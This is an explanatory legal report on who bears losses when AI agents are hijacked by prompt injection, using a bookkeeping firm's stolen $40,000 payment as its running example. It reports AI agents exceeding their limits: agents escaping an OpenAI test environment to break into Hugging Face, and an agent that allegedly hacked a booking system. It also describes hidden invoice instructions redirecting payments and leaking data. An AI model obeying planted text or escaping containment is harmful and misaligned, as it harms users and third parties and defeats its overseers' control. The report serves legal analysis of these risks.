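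Business transfers usually come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted in similar form. If the bank and its customer have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally bears the loss from an order that passes. The hijacked agent's order would pass, because it came from the firm's system with the firm's credentials. It usually doesn't help the firm that the order named the supplier but gave the thief's account number, because a receiving bank that is unaware of the mismatch may generally rely on the number.

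A consumer whose personal agent paid a thief would have a better but still uncertain case. Regulation E protects her if someone else started the transfer without her authority, and she would argue that the thief did. The bank could reply that she gave the agent her login. A consumer who gives another person access to her account generally bears the loss from that person's transfers until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. That exception fits software under a stranger's control much less well than it fits a bank card lent to a relative.

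Britain requires banks to refund many payments that fraudsters trick customers into making, including those made by very small businesses. A bookkeeping firm there would still have to persuade its bank that deceiving the firm's AI agent counts as deceiving the firm.

### Negligence and the thief's crime

If the bank won't refund the money, the firm may try to recover it from its vendor. To win a negligence claim, the firm must prove that the vendor owed it a duty of care, breached that duty, and so caused a loss of a kind that the law compensates. Under strict liability, the firm would not have to prove carelessness. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts that consider AI socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Plaintiffs would then have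 to show carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, though the industry has not settled what careful practice is. Calo adds that negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

The vendor's obvious defence is that a criminal caused the loss. American courts sometimes treat a stranger's crime as breaking the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the harm. They are much less willing to do so when the crime was foreseeable, and least willing when the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves a broken lock on the front door of a block of flats can't easily avoid all liability for a burglary by blaming the burglar.

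Prompt injection looks very foreseeable. Researchers described it in 2023, and by 2026 developers were publishing attack success rates for their own models. A vendor selling an agent that reads strangers' invoices and makes payments would struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen a payment instruction planted in an invoice.

But foreseeability does not establish that the vendor was careless. The firm still has to name a precaution that the vendor should have taken and that would probably have prevented this theft. A list of approved accounts is a much stronger choice than a better filter, because nobody can be sure a filter would have caught the line. The firm could show that the payment would have failed because the thief's account was not on the list, and that the vendor could have built the feature cheaply. The Hand formula favours such a precaution for the same reasons.

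The vendor will also argue that the firm was careless, because it gave the agent power to pay new accounts and perhaps switched off a confirmation step. Most American states reduce a claimant's damages by its share of the fault, so if a jury found the firm 40% at fault, the firm would recover at most $24,000. In many of those states, the firm would get nothing if its share exceeded half. A few other states award nothing to a claimant who was at all at fault.

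Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that a claimant doesn't always have to explain what happened inside the AI. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from that alone. The comparison only partly helps the firm, because properly designed cars should almost never run red lights, whereas even the most resistant models sometimes follow planted instructions. A hijacking alone is therefore weak evidence that anyone was careless. Letting an agent send $40,000 to an unknown account without any check is better evidence, and a court can understand it without examining the model.

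The firm also has to prove that the hidden line caused the payment, and to do so it needs the original attachment and the agent's logs, which the vendor may hold. If the firm assumes it paid an ordinary forged invoice and deletes the email, it loses its best evidence against the vendor.

A claim against the developer is harder because the developer has no contract with the firm, did not design the payment tool and does not know which accounts the firm trusts. Lior thinks leading AI companies are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that those who host and deploy models should share it when their choices contribute to the harm. The claim would be stronger if the developer had assured vendors that its model was safe to use without further checks. If it had warned them to add checks on payments, it could argue that the vendor ignored the warning.

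### Product liability and purely financial loss

Even a firm that proves carelessness and causation may recover nothing, because it has lost only money. In most American states, the economic-loss rule prevents the buyer of a defective product from recovering purely financial losses through negligence or product liability, so the buyer has to rely on the contract. The rule exists partly to stop buyers from using tort law to escape agreements about who bears commercial risks. The vendor's contract probably disclaims most losses, so the rule may defeat the firm's claim. Exceptions vary by state, but often include one for a seller's fraudulent statements.

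The result can change if a hijacking causes physical damage. Suppose a planted instruction made a building-management agent turn off the heating in January, and the pipes burst. The damaged walls and furniture are property other than the agent itself, so the economic-loss rule would not ordinarily prevent their owner from suing the vendor.

He would then have to show that the agent counts as a product. American product-liability law developed around physical goods, and defendants argue that AI systems are services or that their output is expression. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother claimed that chatbot conversations had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal court in Florida let product-liability claims proceed in 2025. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that the court was ruling on a motion to dismiss, when the judge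 assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true. The court therefore did not decide that the chatbot was defective or that it had caused the death.

A claim of defective design usually requires showing that the maker could feasibly have used a safer design. Frankfurt Kurnit expects claimants to argue that an agent lacked adequate guardrails, needed no human approval for high-stakes actions, or was not tested against foreseeable misuse. The invoice agent's lack of a list of approved accounts would support this argument well, since vendors can plainly build such a list cheaply. A vendor could better defend a design that let some attacks through because blocking them would have made the agent useless.

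Claimants may also say that the vendor failed to warn them. Vendors can defend themselves with published warnings that agents are vulnerable to planted text. But such a warning also proves that the vendor knew about the danger, which makes it harder to excuse a payment tool with no limits. The defense also depends on how useful the warning was. An office manager who read "AI can make mistakes" would not learn from it that a supplier's invoice might contain invisible commands.

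### The customer's leaked data

The economic-loss rule is one of several obstacles for the customer whose personal data the agent emailed to a stranger. He can sue the firm for breaking an express or implied promise to protect his data, or for carelessness. The evidence of carelessness is strong, because the agent did not need customer records to pay invoices. Proving harm is usually harder. He can show a loss if a criminal opens a credit card in his name, but if nothing has happened yet, American courts disagree about when fear of future fraud is enough, and a federal court will require a concrete injury.

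His employees or family members, whose details were in the same file, have no contract with the firm, so they would have to rely on negligence or a privacy statute. All of them would find it even harder to sue the vendor or developer, which may never have known that the firm kept such files where its agent could reach them.

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Dickinson Wright points out that exposing personal information triggers state breach-notification laws, and that further federal and state rules apply to health records. A notification law helps victims protect themselves but does not necessarily compensate them. The law may also be the only reason the customer learns of the leak, assuming the firm notices it.

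Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the customer is in a better position. The firm decides why and how it uses his data, which makes it the controller, while the vendor is usually a processor acting on the firm's behalf. Both must take security measures appropriate to the risk. In a 2023 case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that the controller must prove its security was appropriate, although a successful attack does not by itself prove that it was inadequate. The court also held that a well-founded fear that criminals will misuse the data can count as damage.

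That reverses the most difficult part of the American claim, because the firm would have to justify giving an invoice agent access to customer records, and it has no good reason. The GDPR can also make a processor liable, but mainly for breaking its own duties or going outside the controller's instructions. A vendor would try to show that the firm chose to connect the records. The customer would reply that a processor goes outside the controller's instructions when its software obeys a thief's.

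Consumer-protection law offers another route, mostly through public authorities. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general can act against companies for poor data security or for overstating how safe a product is. If a vendor advertises that its agent "blocks prompt injection" because it stopped every attack in an old, fixed set, a regulator could reasonably call that misleading, since adaptive attackers often beat defences that had near-perfect test scores. The customer cannot sue under the FTC's statute, and some state laws that allow private suits would not help the bookkeeping firm, because it bought the agent as a business.

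### Who "accessed" the computer

Hijacked agents can also break into other people's systems. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, the main federal hacking statute, a victim that lost at least $5,000 can sue someone who intentionally accessed its computer without authorisation. Software is not a legal person, so a court must decide which person accessed the computer. The Ninth Circuit addressed that question on 4 August 2026 in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may lawfully access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

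Perplexity's browser, Comet, has an assistant that can shop for the user. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for its next step. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon throughout. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store, and Perplexity had refused to make the assistant identify itself so that Amazon could block it. In March 2026 a district court barred the assistant from Amazon's site while the case continued.

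At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving a key to Perplexity, which then entered Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia. The court did not have to answer, because it held that the assistant was a tool and that the statute applies to persons, so the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's site. It reached the same result under California's equivalent statute and lifted the ban. It also invoked the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the accused's favour, because Amazon's reading might have made ordinary users criminals.

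The court limited its ruling to these facts and expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions under tort law, which includes negligence. Amazon can still enforce its terms of service against users. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports, and the case has gone back to the district court.

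Suppose the hidden line hijacked the bookkeeping agent and sent it into a supplier's private web portal to copy the price list. If the agent works through the office manager's browser, then under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, she would be the person who accessed the portal. But she didn't intend to take anything, so a CFAA claim against her should fail. The thief had the intent but never contacted the portal himself. California's statute fits him better because it also covers someone who "causes" another's computer to be accessed without permission. The vendor didn't intend the intrusion and, under the same Ninth Circuit reasoning, didn't access the portal.

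That result depends partly on the product's design. Some agents run on the vendor's own machines, as in the ShadowLeak demonstration, where the stolen data left from OpenAI's servers. Ropes & Gray warns that courts may treat an agent differently if it contacts other companies' systems directly. In comments published with McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman reads the ruling as inviting courts to examine exactly what a provider does for its users. On his reading, the provider itself becomes the legally relevant actor at some undefined point. A vendor past that point would still have the defence that it intended no break-in.

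The user's position is weaker when there is no thief to blame. Axios describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. Treating the agent as his tool makes the intrusion his act, even though he may have wanted only a place in the class.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

No outsider manipulated the agents in the most important pending cases. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's investigators believe the agents went there to look for solutions to the hacking exercises they were working on, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents used one flaw in Hugging Face's software that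 exposed credentials and another that let them run their own code. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face says the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests.

On 29 September a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California state court over the hack of Hugging Face. The group alleges that about 700 agents took part and that OpenAI had run the tests without the filters meant to stop dangerous hacking (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). It seeks an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, but no damages. Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. LASST says it has the right to sue because it diverted staff and money to deal with the incident, including by educating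 regulators and the public (The Pulse of NH, *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

LASST's main claim is that OpenAI "knowingly and without permission" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused the access. It also relies on a California law in force since January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes the provision, which bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Even with that defense barred, LASST still has to show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it.

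*Amazon v. Perplexity* gives OpenAI less protection than it gave Perplexity. OpenAI set the task and ran the software itself, with no customer in between, so if the agents were tools, they were OpenAI's tools.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader suit on 16 November that depends less on proving that OpenAI meant to hack anyone. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing. He also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a considerable number of people and that the harm outweighs its social value. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, did so in a flawed environment, and did not oversee them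 properly. He alleges that the company ignored or missed earlier signs of escape, and that it told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 incidents are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not confirmed attacks. California seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted each incident as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations differently. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order changing how it tests models could matter far more.

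OpenAI replied that California's lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That reply may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were no worse than its competitors', but a court that follows *The T.J. Hooper* would not excuse a company merely because its whole industry was careless. The reply also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the problem.

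Dickinson Wright groups a Florida suit with LASST's, but the Florida suit is less closely connected to the break-in. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is stamped as filed on 1 June, before the attack. Florida is also suing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. It has since asked for a temporary order that would, among other things, stop the company from developing new models without guardrails approved by a third party. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident. As of 17 November, no court had ruled on California's allegations, and LASST's suit was also undecided in early November.

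The suits matter for hijacked agents because they raise the question of when a company is liable for actions it neither ordered nor expected. If a court found that OpenAI "knowingly" caused the intrusion because it knew how its agents might behave, a victim of a hijacked agent could try the same argument against a vendor that knew its product was easy to hijack. The vendor could reasonably reply that OpenAI's agents were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them, whereas a hijacked agent is pursuing the hijacker's. The hijacker's guilty intent also makes him an obvious wrongdoer, so the vendor and deployer can present themselves as his victims.

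Foreseeability may be easier to prove when an agent is hijacked than when it escapes. California has to show from OpenAI's own warnings and earlier incidents that an escape was predictable, while anyone suing over a planted instruction can cite years of published attacks on commercial products. But the bookkeeping firm could have read the same publications, so they may also reduce the damages it can recover from the vendor. The vendor could not use that argument against a stranger whose data leaked, because he had no part in choosing the agent.

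Neither California case includes a claim for Hugging Face's losses. Even if OpenAI loses both, judges will still have to decide how much a company owes a stranger harmed by its agent, and whether a criminal's part in the harm reduces that amount.

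## How contracts and insurance shift the loss

The bookkeeping firm's $40,000 claim against its vendor may be worth very little, even if the vendor was careless, because the firm accepted the vendor's terms of service. If those terms resemble those of large AI companies, the firm can recover no more than it paid for the product over the past year. Its insurer might pay far more, but insurers wrote most of their policies with deceived employees in mind, not hijacked software.

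### Who answers for the agent's actions

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for whatever an agent does or shares on their behalf, including payments, with no exception for an agent that was following a stranger's instructions. Users must also set limits, review the agent's actions, and promptly raise any payment errors with their bank. Contacting the bank won't help the bookkeeping firm much, because the bank can probably refuse a refund.

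Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have much the same effect without mentioning agents. Business customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts and for deciding when a person should review the model's output. Anthropic provides the service "as is", with no promise about how well it works.

The terms for individual users are blunter. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all "Actions", meaning anything Claude does on their behalf, and tell them not to rely on an action without independently confirming its accuracy. An office manager who followed that advice would have to check every payment herself, which is much of the work she wanted the agent to do. These terms can also apply to a business, because Anthropic's commercial terms don't cover a firm's use of a Claude Pro subscription.

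Both companies promise business customers an indemnity, which is an agreement to pay for legal claims against the customer. It covers only claims that the AI's output infringed intellectual property, such as a copyright. Microsoft and Google have made similar copyright promises since 2023. Indemnities of this kind don't cover claims over personal data that a customer's agent emails out.

Developers can defend treating copyright claims differently from hijackings. They choose the training data, so they control much of the copyright risk, whereas the harm from a hijacking depends on permissions that the deployer granted. But how easily planted text fools the model depends largely on the developer, and how much the payment tool will accept depends on its vendor. The terms leave the deployer with those parts of the risk too.

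### What the firm could recover

Anthropic caps its liability to business customers at the fees they paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI has the same cap, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary from a service that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set a lower cap for products still in testing.

| Terms | Most the customer can recover | Indemnity for claims by others |
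|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Intellectual property only |
| Anthropic, beta services | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less | None |
| Anthropic, consumer | $100 or six months' fees, whichever is more | None |
| OpenAI, business | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Intellectual property only |

Suppose the invoice agent's vendor copied Anthropic's business terms and charges the firm $100 a month.

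- After a year or more as a customer, the firm could recover at most 12 × $100 = $1,200, or 3% of its loss.
- If the theft happened in the third month, the limit would be $300.
- If the agent was a beta product, the limit would be $1,000 at most.
- To recover the full $40,000, the firm would have to be paying over $3,300 a month.

If the office manager had instead used a $20-a-month consumer subscription directly, the limit would be $120.

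The cap makes much of the argument about fault irrelevant to what the firm recovers. A jury that found the firm 40% to blame would cut its damages to $24,000, but the firm would still receive only $1,200. In a state that reduces damages in proportion to fault and has no cut-off above which the firm recovers nothing, the firm's share of the blame would change what it receives only if that share exceeded 97%.

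The firm might not recover even $1,200. Anthropic's terms also exclude indirect and consequential losses, and a vendor using the same wording could argue that money stolen by a third party is such a loss. The firm would have to take the dispute to an arbitrator in San Francisco, which few firms would do for $1,200, and it could not join a class action with other victims.

OpenAI's business terms may make it slightly easier for customers to recover losses than Anthropic's do. ConductAtlas quotes a clause from the version of 1 January 2026 that exempts gross negligence and wilful misconduct from the limits on liability. The only exception in the liability clause of Anthropic's business terms is for indemnities. Gross negligence is an extreme lack of care, so a customer would need much stronger evidence to prove it than in an ordinary claim.

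A similar cap limits what the vendor can recover from the developer. Suppose 1,000 firms each pay the vendor $1,200 a year, and the vendor spends $200,000 of that revenue on Anthropic's models. If 100 of the firms each lose $40,000 to the same forged invoice, their losses come to $4 million. The vendor owes them at most $120,000 in total, and it can recover that from Anthropic only by showing that Anthropic was at fault. The firms bear at least 97% of the loss whether or not the vendor recovers anything.

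### "Solely responsible"

One large provider's updated Commercial Terms reportedly go further, making the business customer "solely responsible" if the provider's AI makes a mistake. Dickinson Wright, which describes the terms, doesn't name the provider, but it is probably Meta. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* describes an update, due to take effect on 30 October 2026, that places responsibility for AI errors entirely on customers. A business could refuse the terms only by giving up all commercial use of Meta's products.

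Under30CEO's *AI Liability*, which relies on other news reports, adds that Meta's customers would have to cover the company's losses and legal fees in claims over its Business Agents. If so, a shop whose Meta agent leaked a buyer's address might have to pay for Meta's lawyers as well as its own.

Moon (2026) reported in *Meta is delaying its controversial new business terms amid scraping concerns* on 24 October that Meta was postponing the terms. She attributes the criticism of them to a plan to collect business accounts' content for training AI, so the delay doesn't suggest that Meta will soften the rules on liability.

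The phrase is less unusual than the reaction to it implies, since OpenAI already makes users "solely responsible" for actions they take through connected apps. Anthropic's and OpenAI's ordinary terms also leave nearly all of the $40,000 loss with the customer, so the reported duty to pay Meta's legal costs would matter more to a small business than the word "solely".

### Where the terms stop

The customer whose data leaked never accepted the vendor's or the developer's terms, so no liability cap in those terms limits his claim against either of them. He still has to show that they owed him a duty, but if he succeeds, he can recover his whole loss.

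The contracts can then move that cost to the vendor. Anthropic's commercial terms require the vendor to defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to the vendor's "Inputs", and to pay any judgment. Inputs are whatever the vendor or its users submit to the model. When the vendor's software passes the thief's invoice to Claude, the invoice arguably becomes an Input, even though a stranger wrote it. If the customer sued Anthropic and won $50,000, Anthropic could ask the vendor for all of it.

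The liability cap doesn't apply to indemnities, so the vendor could owe Anthropic far more than it could recover from Anthropic. The vendor would argue that a claim about a weak model is about Anthropic's own conduct. The terms excuse the vendor to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's fraud, wilful misconduct, violations of law or breach of the agreement, but they don't mention negligence. An arbitrator might hesitate to make a small vendor pay for the developer's carelessness under such general wording.

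Consumers have some protection from one-sided terms. Anthropic acknowledges that some places do not allow all of its disclaimers, and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) direct residents of Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area to separate terms. In Britain and the European Union, an unfair term in a consumer contract does not bind the consumer. A court there could therefore refuse to enforce a $120 liability cap that it found unfair.

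The bookkeeping firm gets much less help, because American courts generally enforce liability caps that businesses have accepted, even when one of them is tiny and never read the terms. California law, which governs Anthropic's business contracts outside Europe, doesn't let a company limit its liability for wilful injury, but the vendor in this case did not intend the theft. The firm may even have used similar clauses against its own customers. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) recommends that businesses offering AI tools to the public carefully draft limits on their liability.

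Large buyers can get different contracts. US government agencies that buy Claude through the reseller Carahsoft have their own edition of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. A bank might ask for a higher liability cap, or for an indemnity that covers data leaks. Unlike better training, such a concession doesn't benefit the model's other users.

Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI companies' consumer terms, points out that a vendor can also promise more than its developer does. The invoice agent's vendor could offer to refund any payment its software sent to an account outside the manager's approved list, up to $50,000. If the list works, the promise costs the vendor almost nothing. The firm would also learn more from the promise than from a published attack success rate, because a vendor with a weak payment tool couldn't afford to make it.

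### What ordinary policies might pay

Businesses buy several kinds of insurance that could respond to a hijacking, and each covers a different part of the loss.

A crime policy is the most likely to cover the stolen $40,000. Such policies often cover "computer fraud", but American courts have disagreed about whether that includes a forged change of bank details. In *Apache Corp. v. Great American Insurance* (2016), thieves emailed an oil company a letter saying that a supplier had changed banks. An employee phoned the number on the letter, which belonged to the thieves, and the company then sent them about $7 million. The Fifth Circuit ruled that the policy did not cover the payments because the company had chosen to make them and the email was only incidental. In *American Tooling Center v. Travelers* (2018), the Sixth Circuit ruled that a policy did cover about $834,000 that a manufacturer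 had paid to a thief posing as its supplier.

A hijacked agent is closer to computer fraud than either of those cases, because the thief's text acted directly on software and no employee decided to trust it. The insurer could answer that the firm gave the software permission to pay and that the software sent an ordinary payment order. Some policies also exclude losses from data entered by someone with authority to use the system, which raises the question of whether the agent or the thief entered the account number.

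Many insurers now sell separate cover for "social engineering", usually with a lower limit. The wording often requires that someone deceived an employee, so it may not cover the poisoned invoice, because the office manager never saw the hidden line. If the policy did apply, with a $100,000 limit and a $5,000 deductible, the firm would receive $35,000, compared with $1,200 from the vendor. If the policy required a phone call to confirm new bank details and nobody made one, the firm might receive nothing.

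An insurer that pays a claim can normally sue whoever caused the loss, but it has only the rights its customer had. The vendor's liability cap therefore applies to the firm's insurer too, which could pay $35,000 and recover no more than $1,200 from the vendor.

Cyber insurance is more useful if the agent instead leaks a customer's data. It commonly pays for investigators, legal advice, notices to the people affected and their claims. Some policies apply only after unauthorised access to a system, and an insurer might object that the agent had permission to open the records. Wording that covers any unauthorised disclosure of personal data avoids that dispute.

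Professional liability insurance covers claims that a business did its work badly, so it mainly protects the vendor. It pays only what the vendor legally owes. Because of the cap, the vendor's insurer doesn't pay most of the firm's loss either, although it could have to pay the full amount of a claim for leaked data from someone outside the contract. General liability insurance usually covers physical damage, such as the burst pipes in the earlier heating example.

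### Exclusions and policies written for AI

Older policies rarely mention AI, so insurers and policyholders must argue over how wording written for other purposes applies to it. Since 2025, some insurers have tried to settle the question by excluding AI-related claims. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion of claims arising from almost any use of AI, for professional liability and two kinds of management liability policy. Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

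Berkley's exclusion could leave an AI agent's vendor with professional liability insurance that doesn't cover its main business. Verisk's could leave whoever owns the flooded building's agent without cover for a neighbour's damaged walls. Neither exclusion was written for the crime policy that might replace the $40,000. Insurers decide whether to use these exclusions, so a deployer has to read its own policy, preferably before renewal, to find out whether it contains one.

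Other insurers have instead made AI coverage explicit. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition began adding wording that covers both security failures involving AI and fraudulent payment instructions sent with deepfakes. That removes some doubt, but the deepfake wording may not cover a payment triggered by white text hidden in an invoice.

Insurance specifically for AI is newer. In 2025, Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, launched a policy with underwriters at Lloyd's of London that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. This would cover a chatbot that becomes less accurate, but it may not cover an agent that is hijacked. If planted invoices fooled the agent 0.2% of the time when it was assessed and still do, its performance has not declined, so the policy may not cover the firm's $40,000 loss.

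The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also launched in 2025, ties insurance more closely to security. It created a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, that requires independent audits and tests against attacks, and it offers insurance to companies that meet the standard. The bookkeeping firm would learn more from an audit of the whole product than from a test of the model alone. The benefit depends on whether the auditors use adaptive attackers.

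### Whether insurers can price the risk

Insurers usually set premiums from past losses, but very few losses from hijacked agents are on public record. Attack success rates are a poor substitute because they don't show how many planted instructions a firm will receive. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Rogue AI Agents Pose Uncertain Legal Risk For Company* (2026) describes Anthropic's legal risk from its own agents as potentially vast and unknown, and an outside insurer has less information than Anthropic.

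Insurers can offer cover without a long history of losses. They sold cyber policies before they had much experience of cyber losses, and most policies last only a year, so an insurer that charged too little can raise its prices. Companies also discover payment thefts within weeks, when suppliers ask for their money. Insurers could learn from these claims fairly quickly if they recorded whether an agent made the payment and why.

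A harder problem is that many customers could suffer the same loss at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $40,000 theft. The expected loss is $400 per firm. If the thefts are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year and rarely more than 130, so charging each firm slightly more than $400, plus expenses, would normally be enough.

Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same agent, and that each year there is a 2% chance that thieves find a forgery that works on half of them. The average risk to each firm is still 1%, and the expected loss is still $4 million a year. But in most years the insurer pays nothing, and in a bad year it pays

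5,000 × $40,000 = $200 million,

which is 50 years' worth of expected losses. The insurer would need far more capital, a limit on its total payments, or customers who use a variety of agents. An exclusion may therefore be a reasonable response even from an insurer that has estimated the average loss correctly.

Insurers can also reduce the risk by requiring safeguards. After heavy losses from ransomware, many cyber insurers began asking whether applicants used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. In 2022 the American insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, claiming the company had overstated its use of this protection. The two sides later agreed to cancel the policy.

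A list of approved accounts would be a sensible requirement for an invoice agent, because an insurer can check that the list exists and that the agent can't edit it. Requiring the manager to confirm each payment would be harder to enforce, since the insurer can't tell whether she read the account number. An honest firm could also lose its cover under this requirement. If the manager told the insurer that she confirmed every new payment, but later switched the prompts off because they kept interrupting her, the insurer might refuse the claim, and the firm would recover only the vendor's $1,200.

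## New statutes and bills on liability for agents

The newest laws would probably leave the bookkeeping firm to bear its $40,000 loss. The European Union's revised product-liability law covers software and stops makers from blaming a hacker, but it compensates people, not companies, and probably doesn't cover stolen money. California has barred a defence that vendors of hijacked agents rarely need. The best-known bill in the US Congress concerns agents that break into other people's computers, which the invoice agent did not do.

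| Measure | Status | Who must comply | Main rule | Remedy | Effect on the $40,000 claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Makers of products, including software | Pay for harm that defects cause | Compensation for individuals | None |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Reporting from 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Makers of software and connected devices | Build securely, issue updates, report exploited flaws | Fines and corrective orders | None directly |
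| AI Act, Article 15 (EU) | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Providers of high-risk AI | Make systems resistant to manipulation | Fines and corrective orders | None |
| AI Liability Directive (EU) | Withdrawn in 2025 | Anyone at fault for harm done through AI | Easier proof of causation | Damages under national law | Might have helped |
| AB 316 (California) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | No defence that the AI acted autonomously | No new right to sue | Small |
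| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | Announced 1 October 2026, not law | Developers and operators of agents | Reasonable safeguards, no reckless operation | Criminal penalties, civil liability, court orders | Probably none |
| AI LEAD Act (US) | Introduced September 2025, not law | Developers and some deployers | Product liability for AI | Damages | Uncertain |

### What the Product Liability Directive changes

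Directive 2024/2853 replaces European rules from 1985. Axios expects it to make compensation easier to obtain for people harmed by defective commercial AI software. EU governments had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and the 1985 rules still govern products that companies put on the market before that date. Agents change after they go on sale, so the relevant date may be open to dispute. A vendor that replaces the model inside an old product may have modified the product enough to bring it under the new rules.

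The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. American courts have not yet settled whether software is a product. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity, but a vendor that builds such software into an agent it sells is responsible for the software's defects.

A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused it, but need not prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use, the other products it will foreseeably connect to, and any cybersecurity requirements relevant to safety.

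A vendor could reasonably answer a complaint about the model alone by arguing that nobody is entitled to expect immunity from prompt injection, because no current model has it. That argument is weaker against a complaint about the whole product, because people may well be entitled to expect that instructions in a stranger's email won't make an agent wipe their files. Makers have a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Researchers described indirect prompt injection in 2023, so that defence should fail for any agent sold under the new rules.

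The directive's rule on third parties is the most relevant one for hijacked agents. Under Article 13, a maker's liability is not reduced because someone else's act also contributed to the damage, and the preamble gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. In an American negligence case, the vendor could argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. A European maker of a defective agent could not make that argument, but it could still ask the court to reduce the award for the claimant's own carelessness, such as failing to install a security update.

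A maker is normally not liable if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale, but it loses that defence if the product became unsafe because the maker failed to supply an update within its control. Suppose someone publishes a new injection method a year after a household buys an agent. A vendor that could have issued a fix but did not can't rely on the agent having been safe when sold. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so the much greater resistance of Claude Opus 5 does not by itself make every product built on Opus 4.8 defective.

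The directive also helps claimants with evidence, which was one of the bookkeeping firm's main difficulties under American law. Once a claimant shows that his claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can rebut either presumption.

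The agent's vendor and the model's developer could both be liable, each for the full amount, because the model is a component of the agent. The developer would not be liable if the defect lay in the vendor's design, such as a tool that deletes files without the user's confirmation. Neither company can use its contract to limit what it owes the injured person, so a $120 cap in consumer terms would have no effect on such a claim.

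### Whether stolen money counts as damage

All of this helps a claimant only if the directive covers their loss. It covers death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Only natural persons can claim, and the directive excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for work.

| Loss from a hijacked agent | Does the directive cover it? | Reason |
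|---|---|---|
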